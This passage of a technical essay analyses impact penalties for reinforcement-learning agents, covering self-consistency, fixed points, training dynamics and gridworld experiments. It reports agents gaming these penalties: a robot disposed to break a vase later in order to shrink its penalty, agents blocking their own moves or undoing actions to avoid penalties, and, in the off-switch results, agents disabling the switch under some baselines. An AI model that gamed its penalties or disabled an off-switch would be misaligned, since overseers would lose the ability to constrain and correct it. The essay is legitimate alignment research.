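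So this way of choosing selects the harmful policy. The impact term can only subtract from the robot's score, so an intact vase adds nothing, and the robot can reduce the penalty by being disposed to break the vase later.

The highest-scoring policy is not always self-consistent, or "ratifiable". Bell and colleagues illustrate this with a version of Newcomb's problem, in which someone who can predict the agent's policy fills an opaque box only if the agent is going to leave a second, transparent box behind. Always taking only the opaque box earns 10, and always taking both earns 5. But under any policy, taking both boxes earns 5 more than taking only the opaque one, so only the policy of taking both is ratifiable. They prove that a reinforcement learner that chooses actions by their learned values can settle only on a ratifiable policy. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform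 Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) cites this result as a reason for evaluating policies more directly. For an impact penalty that would be a mistake, at least here, because direct evaluation favors breaking the vase.

The vase example yields a similar gap if the task reward is available only on the first step. Under the policy "break the vase now, and if it is still intact later, break it then", the robot would break the vase after a pause for no reward, so D is 1 and breaking it on the first step is worth 0.8. The robot never has to carry out the second half of this policy, because it breaks the vase on the first step. If it did pause, breaking the vase would bring a penalty and no reward, so the best action would be to leave the vase alone. A policy that is optimal in every state therefore never breaks the vase after the first step. This makes D equal to 10 on the first step,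 so such a policy doesn't break the vase then either.

This is why self-consistency has to require a policy to be optimal in every state. The definition that Mandal and colleagues use only requires it to be optimal from the starting states. The threatening policy meets that definition because the robot never reaches the state in which carrying out the threat would be a bad idea.

### A known last step

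If the episode has a known last step, designers can resolve the circularity by backward induction. The penalty for an action depends on what the agent would do later, and the agent does nothing after the last step, so designers can compute that step's penalties without knowing its future policy. They then work out what the agent does at that step, use the result to compute the penalties for the step before, and continue back to the first step. Except where actions tie, this procedure yields exactly one policy.

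The resulting policy depends on how the designers value a vase that is intact at the end. Suppose they count it only for the final step. On that step, breaking the vase removes 1 from the auxiliary total, so the weighted penalty is 0.2 and the robot breaks it. On the step before, pausing would only delay the breakage by one step, so the penalty is again 0.2. The same reasoning applies to every earlier step, so the robot breaks the vase at the start.

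Now suppose the designers assume that a vase left intact at the end will stay intact, and value it at 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10. On the last step the weighted penalty is 2, so the robot leaves the vase alone. One step earlier, pausing is worth 1 + 0.9 × 10 = 10, so the penalty is again 2, and the robot leaves the vase alone throughout.

The robot is indifferent when D is 5. If the final value is below 5, the robot breaks the vase on the first step, and if it is above 5, the robot never does. In ordinary discounted problems, a final value matters less the further away it is, because an agent N steps from the end multiplies it by γᴺ. Here it matters just as much in an episode of a million steps as in an episode of one, because each step's decision determines the penalty for the step before and so passes the final value's effect back to the start.

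### Why a self-consistent policy always exists

Even without a last step, there is at least one self-consistent policy, meaning that no other policy is better under the penalty it produces. This holds if the numbers of states and actions are finite, the discount factor is below 1, there is no division by SCALE, and policies may randomize.

The proof uses Kakutani's fixed-point theorem. The theorem concerns a rule that assigns to each point of a closed, bounded, convex set a subset of that same set. If each subset is non-empty and convex, and the subsets do not jump as the point moves (technically, the rule has a closed graph), then some point lies in its own subset. Here the points are policies and the rule is B, so such a point is a self-consistent policy. The conditions hold for the following reasons:

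- A policy is a list of action probabilities for each state. A weighted average of two such lists is another one, so the set of policies is convex, and it is closed and bounded.
- B(π) is non-empty because every ordinary Markov decision process has an optimal policy. It is convex because a policy is optimal in every state exactly when it puts all its probability, in each state, on actions with the highest optimal Q-value. Averaging two policies that do this gives a third that does it.
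- The auxiliary values Qᵢ^π vary continuously with π. Discounting keeps the effect of a small change in the action probabilities small, even over an infinite future. Differences, absolute values and sums preserve continuity, so P_π and r_π vary continuously as well.
- If an action is strictly worse than the best one under r_π, it is still worse under the rewards that sufficiently similar policies produce. Policies that are optimal under those rewards give it zero probability, and so does any policy that they converge to. This gives the closed graph.

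Bell and colleagues prove the general result that a strongly ratifiable policy exists whenever rewards and transitions depend continuously on the policy. Mandal and colleagues warn that the set of optimal policies may not be convex, which seems to contradict the second step. The difference again comes from requiring optimality only from the starting states. A robot at a fork, for example, might choose between two equally good rooms. One policy goes left and another goes right, and each would act badly in the room it doesn't enter. Both are optimal from the fork, because the robot never reaches the room where it would act badly. If the robot averages the two policies, it may enter either room and will sometimes act badly there, so the average isn't optimal. Mandal and colleagues avoid this problem by working with how often the agent visits each state and takes each action there, instead of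 with the policy itself.

The theorem guarantees a self-consistent policy only if the agent can randomize. In Bell and colleagues' example, Death in Damascus, Death predicts the agent's policy and waits in the city where the agent is likely to be. If the agent is sure to go to one city, the other is safer. The only ratifiable policy is to choose each city with equal probability.

The theorem also doesn't cover penalties that jump as the agent's action probabilities change. Suppose Death always goes to the likelier city, and to Damascus if there is a tie. If the agent chooses Damascus with probability at least one half, Aleppo is safe and the agent should always go there. If the probability is lower, Damascus is safe and the agent should always go there, so no policy is ratifiable. A programmer could introduce such a jump into an impact penalty by simulating the agent's most likely action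 instead of drawing from its action probabilities. Dividing by SCALE can also cause a jump where SCALE gets close to zero.

In *Local and Global Stability in Performative Reinforcement Learning*, Mandal (2026) handles jumps by using mixtures of policies. A mixture draws one policy at the start of each episode, and the environment responds to the policy drawn. The mixture is stable if no single alternative policy would do better on average across the resulting environments. Mandal shows that when transitions respond to the policy, even mixtures can fail this test by a fixed margin. The bound on how far they fall short is proportional to how far the transitions can shift. An impact penalty does not change the transitions, so mixtures can come arbitrarily close to stability, however erratic the penalty is.

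Mixtures do not narrow the choice, though, because any mixture of stable policies is itself stable. A robot that draws the vase-breaking policy in 30 per cent of episodes and the vase-sparing policy in the rest earns 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24 on average. Under the same penalties, always breaking would earn 0.3 × 0.8 − 0.7 × 1 = −0.46, and never breaking would earn 0. Neither beats the mixture, so the mixture is stable, as it would be with any other percentage.

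### An agent that simulates itself

A proof that a self-consistent policy exists doesn't give the agent a way to find one. The direct method is for the agent to run a copy of itself from the moment after the pause and see what it does. But the copy also has to choose an action, so it needs to compute its own penalty, which requires running another copy. In the vase example, every copy has the same choice to make in the same state, so if there is no last step, no copy ever chooses an action.

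If the task has a last step, the simulated copies of the robot do finish, but they can require a lot of computation. To find out how long the vase lasts after a pause, the robot has to simulate its choice at every later step, and each simulated choice requires its own set of simulations. If the robot keeps leaving the vase alone, each additional step doubles the work. Thirty steps before the end, one decision takes 2³⁰ simulated decisions, or about a billion. Storing each result the first time it is computed, which amounts to backward induction, cuts this to about thirty.

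Reflective oracles are a theoretical way to stop the regress without a last step. An oracle is an idealized device that a program can consult, and *Reflective Oracles* (2015) concerns oracles that answer questions about programs that may consult the same oracle. A program asks whether some program outputs 1 with a probability greater than p. The oracle must answer yes if the probability is greater than p and no if it is smaller, but may answer at random if the two are equal. Random answers prevent contradictions. For example, a program might ask whether its own probability of outputting 1 is above one half, then output 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. Always answering yes or always answering no would be false. But if the oracle answers yes half the time, the program outputs 1 with a probability of exactly one half, so a random answer is allowed.

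The paper uses an infinite-dimensional version of Kakutani's theorem to prove that such an oracle exists. Each point in the space consists of the oracle's answer probabilities and the programs' output probabilities, and at a fixed point the two agree. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) simplifies this proof, and *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) adapts it to a predictor whose own computations depend on the oracle.

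Suppose the robot asks a reflective oracle, "Would I break the vase after a pause with a probability greater than 1/9?", and breaks it if the answer is yes. An oracle that always answers yes is correct, because the robot then always breaks the vase. An oracle that always answers no is also correct, because the robot then never breaks it. An oracle that answers yes with probability 1/9 is correct too, because the robot then breaks the vase with probability exactly 1/9, and the oracle may randomize when the probability equals the threshold. These oracles produce the same three self-consistent policies as before. The oracle ends the regress, but the robot's policy depends on which oracle it has.

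In *Extending Environments to Measure Self-reflection in Reinforcement Learning*, Alexander, Castaneda and colleagues (2021) study extended environments, which simulate the agent and base their outputs on what it would hypothetically do. A penalty that resumes the agent's policy fits this description, since it depends on what the agent would do after a hypothetical pause. They argue that an agent needs some ability to reflect on itself to do well across many such environments.

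Commenters on Armstrong's posts about impact penalties found related circularity problems. Armstrong described a robot that builds a helper machine and programs it to do nothing until the robot stops pursuing the auxiliary reward. One commenter objected that the helper's behavior depends on which action is best for the auxiliary reward, while the best action depends on what the helper does. The commenter asked Armstrong to use modal logic or to prove that the definition has a non-circular implementation. Armstrong replied that the robot knows how the helper will react because it wrote the helper's program. If the program fixes the helper's response to every move, the designers can then work out the best action without circularity.

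In another exchange, a commenter suggested that designers should also apply an impact penalty when they compute the baseline, rather than have the simulated agent simply maximize the auxiliary reward. When asked to be more concrete, the commenter proposed subtracting the weighted penalty from every auxiliary reward "in a fixpointy way". Armstrong replied that this made no sense to him, and they did not discuss it further.

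In the vase example, before the proposal subtracts anything, pausing is worth 10 in auxiliary reward and breaking is worth 0, so the penalty is 10. With a weight of 0.2, subtracting 0.2 × 10 makes breaking worth −2 and raises the penalty to 12. Subtracting 0.2 × 12 instead makes it worth −2.4 and raises the penalty to 12.4. The penalty settles at 10/(1 − 0.2) = 12.5, and the robot leaves the vase alone. If the weight is 1 or more, the penalty grows without limit and there is no solution. Kakutani's theorem doesn't guarantee one, because nothing keeps the penalty bounded. The commenter's design is circular in a different way from one that resumes the agent's policy. In this example it has one solution or none, whereas resuming the policy can give three.

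### Does the agent stick to its plan?

An agent is time-consistent if a plan that was best when the agent made it is still best when the time comes to carry it out. An agent with a self-consistent policy is time-consistent as long as the penalties don't change, because the policy is optimal in every state. The threatening robot is time-inconsistent. Before the first step, its best plan includes breaking any vase that survives a pause, but after a pause it would rather not break the vase. Its task reward and penalty weight stay the same throughout, so a change of goals can't explain the inconsistency. *Utility from anticipation and personal equilibrium* similarly concludes that people who care about their own expectations can be time-inconsistent even if their preferences are identical in every period.

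Turner had considered the problem in 2018. *Towards a New Impact Measure* penalizes each action separately, partly to ensure what it calls dynamic consistency. It includes a theorem that the score the agent gives a plan now equals the score it expects to give the same plan after carrying out the first few actions. The later score subtracts the penalties already incurred, which on average equal the penalties the agent predicted for those actions. The rest of the later score could differ on average only if the agent expected to revise its model of the world in a particular direction, and an agent that expects that should already have revised it.

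The theorem assumes that the agent measures penalties in a constant unit. This unit is the impact of some small reference action, such as making one paperclip. In the proposed design, the agent re-estimates the unit at every step and keeps the smallest non-zero value so far, so the unit can shrink during a run. If it halves, a penalty that would have been 0.3 becomes 0.6, and the agent may abandon a plan it would otherwise have finished.

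The proof also assumes that the simulated agent waits after each action. If the simulated agent instead resumed the real agent's policy, changing that policy halfway through the plan would change the penalties for the remaining actions, so the two scores could differ.

In 2020 Armstrong argued that AUP agents can still be time-inconsistent. By Armstrong's definition, an agent is time-inconsistent if it would accept a loss to restrict its own later choices. In the example, a robot earns a reward at a blue button, and a red button supplies the auxiliary reward. The direct route takes 8 steps and passes within 3 squares of the red button, so the robot incurs penalties as its ability to reach that button changes. A detour of 46 steps stays at least 7 squares away. But if the robot can block itself from moving south for a while, it incurs one penalty for the block and then takes the direct route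 with no further penalties. The block removes an option that only the simulated agent would have used.

This doesn't contradict the 2018 theorem, which compares two scores for the same plan and doesn't cover whether the agent would sacrifice something to change what its simulated self can do. A commenter pointed out that AUP's penalty defines an ordinary reward function, which normally makes an agent time-consistent, and that the example is an exception because the block is outside the formal environment. Including the block requires a state variable for whether southward moves are blocked, and the reward then depends on that variable. Turner replied that the inconsistency "points to a key problem in impact measurement" and thought that other baselines could produce it too. He added that the inconsistency is sometimes desirable, because the agent's sacrifice may be to gain power in a narrow,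 specialized way when it would otherwise gain power in general.

Armstrong later traced the inconsistency to the maximum over the agent's policies inside the penalty. Resuming the agent's own policy removes that maximum. A robot on its way to the blue button won't press the red one, with or without a pause, so the auxiliary value is 0 in both branches and blocking southward moves gains it nothing. But the penalty for walking past the red button is also 0, and the design no longer limits what the robot is able to do.

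It also gives the robot a different reason to restrict itself. A robot that follows the vase-sparing policy earns 0. If it could remove its own option of leaving the vase alone, outside the formal environment and without losing any reward, it would become a robot that breaks the vase anyway and would earn 0.8. It is time-inconsistent by Armstrong's definition, since it would give up any amount of reward up to 0.8 for the restriction. If the restriction is instead an action inside the environment that takes one step, the penalty applies to it. The vase then survives for one step instead of indefinitely, so the penalty is 0.2 × (10 − 1) = 1.8, while the later gain is only 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72.

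## Can training find a self-consistent policy, and which one?

A simple way to train an agent on a penalty that depends on its own policy is to train in rounds. In each round, the designers compute the penalty from the current policy and hold it fixed while the agent trains. They then recompute it from the policy the agent has learned. If a round ends with the same policy it began with, that policy is self-consistent and training can stop.

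### The start decides

In the example of the robot and the vase, with a penalty weight of 0.2, the net value of breaking the vase is

net(p) = 1 − 0.2/(0.1 + 0.9p)

where p is the probability per step that the current policy breaks it. This is positive if p is above 1/9 and negative if p is below. Suppose the robot starts at p = 0.12. Breaking the vase is then worth 0.04, so in the first round the robot learns to break it at once. The designers recompute the penalty, breaking is now worth 0.8, and the second round changes nothing. If the robot starts at p = 0.10, breaking is worth −0.05, and the robot learns never to break the vase. The policy with p = 1/9 is self-consistent too, but training will not stay there, because the smallest error in estimating p tips the robot to one side or the other.

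Untrained agents usually pick their actions roughly at random. A robot with two actions therefore starts at p = 1/2 and ends up breaking the vase. If it had eight more actions that did nothing, it would start at p = 1/10 and end up sparing the vase.

The threshold is (λ − 0.1)/0.9, where λ is the penalty weight, so designers can move the threshold by changing λ. A robot that starts at 1/2 will learn to spare the vase if λ is above 0.55, even though breaking it remains self-consistent up to λ = 1.

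Most reinforcement learning algorithms adjust the policy a little at a time, so the penalty changes before they finish a round. The threshold is still p = 1/9. Under the current penalty, the advantage of breaking the vase now over waiting is net(p) × 0.1/(0.1 + 0.9p). The second factor is always positive, so a gradual learner also raises p when it is above the threshold and lowers it when it is below.

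When the last step is known, training settles the policy in the same order as backward induction. The first round settles the last step, the second round settles the step before it, and so on. Unless actions tie, training therefore reaches the same policy from any starting policy, in at most as many rounds as there are steps.

### Adding randomness

Designers often make an agent choose partly at random so that it keeps exploring. A common rule gives better actions a higher probability without ruling out worse ones. For the vase, the rule could be

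next p = σ(net(p)/τ), with σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ)

Here σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability, and τ is the temperature. When the temperature is close to 0, the robot nearly always takes the better action, and when it is very high, the robot chooses between the two almost at random. The rule compares breaking the vase now with never breaking it. It leaves out the option of breaking it later, which would make the two actions closer in value whenever breaking the vase is the better choice.

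A self-consistent p is now one that the rule maps to itself.

| Temperature τ | Fixed points | Result of training |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.00005, 0.064 and 0.9997 | Depends on the start |
| 0.2 | 0.98 | Breaks the vase almost at once |
| 1 | 0.67 | Breaks it within two steps, with probability 0.89 |
| 4.5 | 0.54 | Close to tossing a coin at every step |

At τ = 0.1 there are still three fixed points, with the middle one as the threshold, but it has fallen from 0.111 to 0.064. A robot that starts at p = 0.10 now ends up breaking the vase. Its p is 0.37 after one round and above 0.99 after two. This happens because a robot that acts partly at random will sometimes break the vase after a pause, which lowers the penalty for breaking it now.

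As the temperature rises, the threshold and the vase-sparing fixed point move towards each other, and at about τ = 0.18 they meet and disappear. Above that temperature there is only one fixed point, so training ends at the same policy wherever it starts, but under that policy the robot breaks the vase. At τ = 1, training settles near p = 0.67 even if the robot begins with p = 0.

A heavier penalty can reverse this. With λ = 0.8 and τ = 0.1, there is again only one fixed point, but p is practically zero there. Breaking at once would still be self-consistent for a robot that always took the better action, but the net gain of 0.2 is too small to keep it self-consistent with this much randomness. Designers who add randomness to get a single fixed point would therefore have to check which policy it gives them.

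### When retraining converges

Researchers have studied the same kind of training in supervised learning, where a model learns to predict outcomes from data. In *Performative Prediction*, Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) consider predictions that influence what they predict. For example, a bank that expects an applicant to default charges a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. When the data change, the usual response is to retrain the model on the data the last model produced. A model is stable if retraining returns the same model, and optimal if it has the lowest loss when each model is evaluated on the data it produces.

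The stable and optimal values can differ even in a simple case. Perdomo and colleagues use a coin whose chance of heads is ½ + μX + εθX, where X is a feature equal to 1 or −1. The model predicts ½ + θX, so the last term is the model's influence on the coin. Take μ = ε = 0.2. Retraining replaces θ with 0.2 + 0.2θ, so a model that starts at 0 moves to 0.2, 0.24, 0.248 and so on towards the stable value of 0.25. The optimal value is higher, at 1/3, because a more extreme prediction makes the coin more lopsided and therefore easier to predict.

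Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges to a unique stable model under three conditions. The loss must be strongly convex, meaning that it curves upwards by at least a fixed amount everywhere. There must be a maximum rate at which its slope can change. And the data's sensitivity to the model must be less than the minimum curvature divided by that maximum rate. Each round of retraining then shrinks the distance between any two starting models by at least a fixed proportion.

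Without strong convexity, retraining can fail to reach a stable point however weakly the outcome responds to the model. In one of the paper's counterexamples, the loss is proportional to yθ, θ lies between −1 and 1, and the outcome y is εθ. For a fixed y, the loss is linear in θ, so the best θ is at one end of the range. If θ starts positive, retraining sends it to −1, then to 1, then back to −1, and it never reaches the stable value of 0.

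Ordinary reinforcement learning has the same straight-line structure, because the agent's total reward is a sum over states and actions of each reward times how often the agent takes that action in that state. When an action goes from slightly worse than another to slightly better, the optimal policy jumps from never taking it to always taking it. In the vase example, this jump is at p = 1/9. The robot settles on one policy instead of alternating because breaking the vase more often lowers the penalty for breaking it, whereas in the counterexample each move makes the opposite move more attractive. In both cases, two policies on opposite sides of the jump move apart, so the theorem doesn't apply.

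Mandal and colleagues restore the curvature with regularisation, an extra term that rewards the agent for spreading its visits over states and actions. They subtract (α/2)·‖d‖², where d lists the discounted number of times the agent takes each action in each state. Retraining then converges to a unique stable policy if

α > 12·S^(3/2)·(2εᵣ + 5S·εₚ)/(1 − γ)⁴

where S is the number of states, and εᵣ and εₚ measure how strongly the rewards and the transitions respond to the policy. An impact penalty leaves the transitions alone, so εₚ is 0. With the vase example's two states and a discount factor of 0.9, α has to exceed about 680,000 times εᵣ. The condition is sufficient and not necessary, so retraining may well converge with much less. The resulting policy is stable for the regularised task and only approximately stable for the original one. *Performative Reinforcement Learning with Linear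 Markov Decision Process* (2024) extends the convergence result to tasks with very many states, provided that rewards and transitions are linear in a set of known features.

The temperature plays the same role in the vase example. The net value of breaking changes at most 18 times as fast as p, and the slope of σ is at most 1/4, so each round is guaranteed to bring any two starting points closer together if τ is above 18/4 = 4.5. But at that temperature the robot breaks the vase with probability 0.54 per step, almost regardless of the penalty. With a discount factor of 0.996, the 18 becomes 12,450, and the same argument requires a temperature above 3,100 in a task whose only reward is 1.

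### Stable or optimal?

Much of this research treats a stable policy as a substitute for an optimal one, which is harder to find. Mandal and colleagues show that the two can differ even with a single state and two actions. If the agent takes action a with probability θ, the reward is ½ − εθ for a and ½ + εθ for b. Always taking b is stable and gives an average reward of ½ per step. Taking a with probability ¼ gives ½ + ε/8, because it raises the reward for b. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) gives examples in which stable models are arbitrarily worse than the best one, and one in which retraining converges to the model with the highest loss.

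Chen and Huang (2025), in *Achieve Performatively Optimal Policy for Performative Reinforcement Learning*, therefore aim for the optimal policy directly. Their algorithm tries slightly different policies, measures how each one scores in the environment it produces, and moves in the direction that improves the score. They prove that the algorithm gets arbitrarily close to an optimal policy in polynomial time if the environment responds smoothly, every policy visits every state often enough, and a bonus for random behavior is large relative to the environment's response.

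For an impact penalty, success would be a bad outcome. The best-scoring policy in the vase example breaks the vase, and a learner that climbs towards it also does so from more starting points. A policy that breaks the vase with probability p per step scores

p · net(p)/(0.1 + 0.9p)

under its own penalty. This score falls as p rises from 0 to 1/27 and increases from there on. A learner that follows the score therefore ends up breaking the vase from any start above 1/27, while one that treats the current penalty as fixed does so only above 1/9. At p = 0.05 the two learners go in opposite directions. Programmers could create the first kind by accident, for example by choosing between whole policies according to their penalised scores, or by letting an optimiser differentiate through the penalty.

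*The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) drops the requirement that the environment respond weakly, and lets the learner randomize over the policies it has passed through. It treats retraining as an instance of follow-the-leader, an algorithm that picks whatever would have done best over all the rounds so far. If the loss is strongly convex, a random draw from the resulting models converges to stability however the data respond. In an example from Perdomo and colleagues, the outcome is 0 if the model predicts at least ½ and 1 otherwise, so no model is stable, and retraining on only the latest outcome alternates between 0 and 1. With squared loss, retraining on all the outcomes so far means predicting their average. The predictions then hover around ½, and a random draw from them does about as well as any single prediction could.

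Mandal uses an algorithm called Hedge to find the stable mixtures of policies described earlier. It starts with all actions equally likely. After each round, it multiplies the probability of action a in state s by exp(η·Q(s, a)), where η is a step size and Q comes from the current environment, then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. With an impact penalty, the mixture of all the policies from T rounds falls short of stability by an amount that shrinks in proportion to 1/√T. But Hedge starts the two-action robot at p = 1/2. With λ = 0.2, breaking the vase has the higher Q-value in every round, so the mixture converges to a policy that breaks it.

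### Aristocrat utility

Researchers studying teams of learning agents encountered a similar circularity about twenty years earlier. When many agents share one reward, each has trouble telling what its own actions contributed. In *Optimal Payoff Functions for Members of Collectives*, Wolpert and Tumer proposed giving each agent a reward equal to the team's reward minus a term that doesn't depend on that agent's action. An action that raises the agent's own reward then also raises the team's, and a well-chosen term removes much of the noise from the other agents. The nearly ideal term they derived is the average reward the team would get if the other agents acted as they did and this agent drew its action from its usual probabilities. They called the agent's reward with this term subtracted aristocrat utility.

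Those probabilities come from the agent's own policy, so once training on its aristocrat utility changes the agent's behavior, the payoff it was trained on is no longer its aristocrat utility. Wolpert and Tumer call this a self-consistency problem. They avoided it by replacing the agent's action with a fixed one, either a null action that in effect removes the agent from the team or an artificial average of all its actions. They named the resulting payoff wonderful life utility, after the Frank Capra film in which a man sees what his town would be like without him. The null action does the same job as the no-op in an inaction baseline.

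*Time-Extended Payoffs for Collectives of Autonomous Agents* (Tumer and Agogino, 2002) tested these payoffs on simulated rovers that collected tokens on a grid. For aristocrat utility, it avoided the circle by treating every action as equally likely, whatever the rover had learned. In one test, 40 rovers moved for 20 steps on a grid of 400 squares, with the most valuable tokens in a corner. Rovers that each maximized their own collection all headed for the corner and did worse than rovers moving at random. Rovers that each received the team's total as their payoff improved slowly. The fixed-probability and fixed-action payoffs both worked far better, and fixing the action at the average came close to the best possible result. Breaking the circle with a default only slightly reduced how much these teams collected, though the size of the reduction depended on the default.

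### Why a baseline can depend on the policy

Foerster, Farquhar and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Multi-Agent Policy Gradients*, use the original form of aristocrat utility, with the agent's current probabilities, and argue that it causes no self-consistency problem in their method. The method, COMA, belongs to the policy-gradient family. These algorithms adjust the parameters of a policy in the direction

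E[Q(s, a) · ∇log π(a|s)]

where π(a|s) is the probability of action a in state s and ∇ is the gradient with respect to the parameters. The formula makes actions with high Q-values more likely. In practice the estimates are noisy, so programmers subtract a baseline b(s) from Q(s, a). (This baseline is a device for reducing noise and has nothing to do with the baseline state of an impact penalty.)

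Subtracting b(s) doesn't change the expected direction. Since π·∇log π = ∇π, its contribution in a given state is

Σₐ π(a|s) · b(s) · ∇log π(a|s) = b(s) · Σₐ ∇π(a|s) = b(s) · ∇(Σₐ π(a|s)) = b(s) · ∇1 = 0

The action probabilities always add up to 1, so any changes in them sum to zero, and multiplying every change by the same number has no net effect. The proof requires b(s) to be the same for every action. b(s) may depend on the policy, because the algorithm computes it before the update and then treats it as a constant. In COMA, it may also depend on the other agents' actions.

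Suppose an agent has two actions, which bring the team 10 and 0. If it chooses them equally often, its average is 5, and its aristocrat payoffs are 5 and −5. Once it learns to always take the first action, its average is 10 and the payoffs are 0 and −10. The policy has changed both payoffs, but the first action is still better by 10. Foerster and colleagues compared COMA with a version that used an ordinary state value as its baseline, in small battles in the video game StarCraft. COMA won more often in all four scenarios. With five marines on each side, for example, it won 81 per cent of battles and the other version won 71 per cent.

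### Why this does not rescue an impact penalty

A penalty that resumes the agent's policy also compares an action with something that depends on the policy. The same argument does not show that this penalty is harmless, for two reasons.

One is the absolute value. Suppose two actions would leave the agent able to collect 12 and 4 of an auxiliary reward, and let b be what it would collect after a pause. Without the absolute value, the penalties are 12 − b and 4 − b, and the first is larger by 8 whatever b is. With it, they are |12 − b| and |4 − b|. If b is 12, the first action is free and the second costs 8. If b is 4, it is the other way round, and if b is 8, both cost 4. The agent's policy after the pause determines b, so it also determines which action is cheaper. (Removing the absolute value wouldn't be enough in general, because the 12 and the 4 also depend on what the agent does afterwards.)

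The other reason is that the penalty is part of the reward. COMA subtracts its baseline only when it updates the action in the current state, whereas an impact penalty also counts toward the return of every earlier action that led there. For example, if the vase is in a room and the robot is outside, the penalty inside the room changes whether the robot goes in. For a robot that will break the vase as soon as it enters, going in is worth 0.9 × 0.8 − 0.18 = 0.54, where 0.18 is the penalty for shortening the vase's life by a step compared with entering later. For a robot that would spare the vase, going in is worth 0.

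The distinction is easy to miss even without an absolute value. *Difference Rewards Policy Gradients* (Castellini, Devlin et al., 2020) subtracts the aristocrat average from the reward at every step and adds up the results over the episode. Its proof that this leaves the expected gradient unchanged treats the sum of the subtracted averages as independent of the current action. But the later averages depend on later states, so the proof is valid only where actions don't affect those states. Suppose an agent can take a reward of 1 now or walk into a room where it will receive 10 whatever it does. In the room, the average over its actions is also 10, so the adjusted reward is 0 and the agent takes the 1. In general, the adjusted reward averages zero in every state under the agent's own policy, so the expected gradient ignores all future rewards.

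Designers also could not fix an impact penalty by giving it the property that protects COMA, whose baseline has no effect on the expected gradient. The penalty is meant to change what the agent learns to do, and it could not do that without affecting the expected gradient.

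## How do implementations compute the baseline, and what do they cut off?

The formulas for relative reachability and AUP don't depend on the agent's own future policy, because they contain only no-ops and best possible continuations. But an implementation has to work out which state a no-op leads to and what the agent could reach or collect from there. Programmers can calculate these exactly only in the smallest worlds. In larger ones they estimate them, often from the experience of the same agent that the penalty is training, so the penalty depends on where that agent has been and what it has tried. This dependence shrinks as the agent gathers experience, though some training schedules leave more of it than others. The dependence that comes from resuming the agent's own policy doesn't shrink in this way.

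### A simulator and a record of past moves

Krakovna and colleagues tested relative reachability in small gridworlds, using a Q-learning agent that stores one value for each state-action pair. A perfect simulator supplied the outcome of every no-op, so the baseline states and inaction rollouts did not depend on anything the agent had learned.

The reachability values did. The program starts by treating each state as reachable only from itself. When the agent moves from sₜ to sₜ₊₁, the program checks whether the new step completes a shorter route between any two states x and y. In a deterministic world this amounts to

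R(x; y) ← max(R(x; y), R(x; sₜ) · γᵣ · R(sₜ₊₁; y))

A route counts once the agent has made every move along it, even if it made them in different episodes.

Suppose the three-square corridor has no charger, γᵣ is 0.9, and the robot has walked from left to right but never turned back. The program has no record of a way from the middle square to the left-hand one, so the first step to the right carries a penalty of 1/3, for the loss of one state out of three. Once the robot has stepped back from the middle square to the left-hand one, the reachability of the left-hand square rises from 0 to 0.9, and the penalty falls to 0.1/3.

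Missing experience can also make the penalty too small. In a world that changes by itself, the simulator may return a baseline state that the agent has never visited. The program has no record of any move from that state, so it treats it as a dead end, and the agent can't have lost much compared with a dead end. If all the states in the baseline's inaction rollout are new to the agent, the penalty is at most 1/|S|, however much damage the agent has done.

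The training schedule limits both errors. The agent's actions were all random at first, and the random share fell linearly to zero over 9,000 episodes. The agent then ran for another 1,000 episodes without exploring. In a deterministic world, an agent with a settled policy repeats the same moves, so the reachability values should have changed little by that stage.

Krakovna and colleagues estimated attainable utilities from recorded moves too. For each move from state x to state y, the program added the reward at x to the discounted value of y, and raised the value of x to that sum if the sum was larger. The estimates could therefore never fall. This is harmless in a deterministic environment, where each action has only one possible outcome. But if an action yields 10 one time in ten and otherwise nothing, its expected value is 1, and this rule would estimate it at 10 after the first success.

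The rollouts also rely on determinism, because the recursive formula for their value assumes that each state has exactly one successor when the agent does nothing. That assumption fails for this implementation in the off-switch environment, so Krakovna and colleagues have no result there for the stepwise baseline and refer readers to the AUP experiments. They do have results for the two older baselines. With the starting state as the baseline, the agent left the switch alone under every penalty. With inaction since the start as the baseline, the agent left the switch alone when relative reachability or attainable utility counted any change, and disabled it when they counted only losses.

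Designers who know the transition probabilities can close this gap by replacing RV(I(s)) in the formula with the expected rollout value of the next state. If they have only a simulator, they have to average over many runs. Each run has to be long, because with a discount factor of 0.996 it takes about 750 steps to cover 95 per cent of the weight.

Krakovna and colleagues left computing the baseline without a simulator to future work. By the recursion, RV(s) is the value of doing nothing forever in a world where each state gives a reward of (1 − γ) · V(s), so one approach would be to learn it from the times the agent actually does nothing. The agent would need to do nothing in every state that matters, including states where that is dangerous.

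### Results for relative reachability

Krakovna and colleagues combined the three baselines with three deviation measures: relative reachability, attainable utility, and a cruder measure that depends only on whether the agent can get back to the baseline state. They ran each combination with 20 random seeds. For every penalty in every environment, they tried eight values of the weight β, from 0.1 to 300, and kept the one with the best average performance over the last 100 episodes.

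"Performance" here is a score that is hidden from the agent and accounts for the side effect in question. On the paper's scale, 1 is the desired behavior and 0 is the harmful one. Designers who had such a score outside the laboratory could reward the agent for it directly. The results therefore show what each penalty can achieve at its best weight, but not how designers would find that weight.

In the sushi world, reaching the goal earns 50. Relative reachability and attainable utility scored 0 with the starting-state baseline, because the agent took the dish off the belt, and close to 1 with either inaction baseline. The cruder measure did well with all three baselines because the agent can't get back to the starting state whatever it does, so the penalty is always at its maximum and doesn't affect the agent's choice.

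In the vase world, taking the vase off the belt earns a reward of 50, and the episode lasts 20 steps. Every penalty with the stepwise baseline did well. With inaction since the start as the baseline, discounted relative reachability scored 0 because the agent offset its action, putting the vase back on the belt after collecting the reward. The undiscounted version avoided offsetting when it counted only losses, because taking the vase off is reversible and so incurs no penalty to offset. Discounted attainable utility, also counting only losses, sometimes avoided offsetting. Krakovna and colleagues attribute this to values that had probably not converged. If so, an estimation error made the agent look safer than the penalty itself would have made it.

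In the box world, a box blocks the way to the goal. The shortest route pushes it permanently into a corner, and a slightly longer route pushes it to where the agent can still move it. Agents penalized with relative reachability or attainable utility chose the longer route with every baseline. Agents penalized with the cruder measure scored 0 throughout, because it gives either push the maximum penalty.

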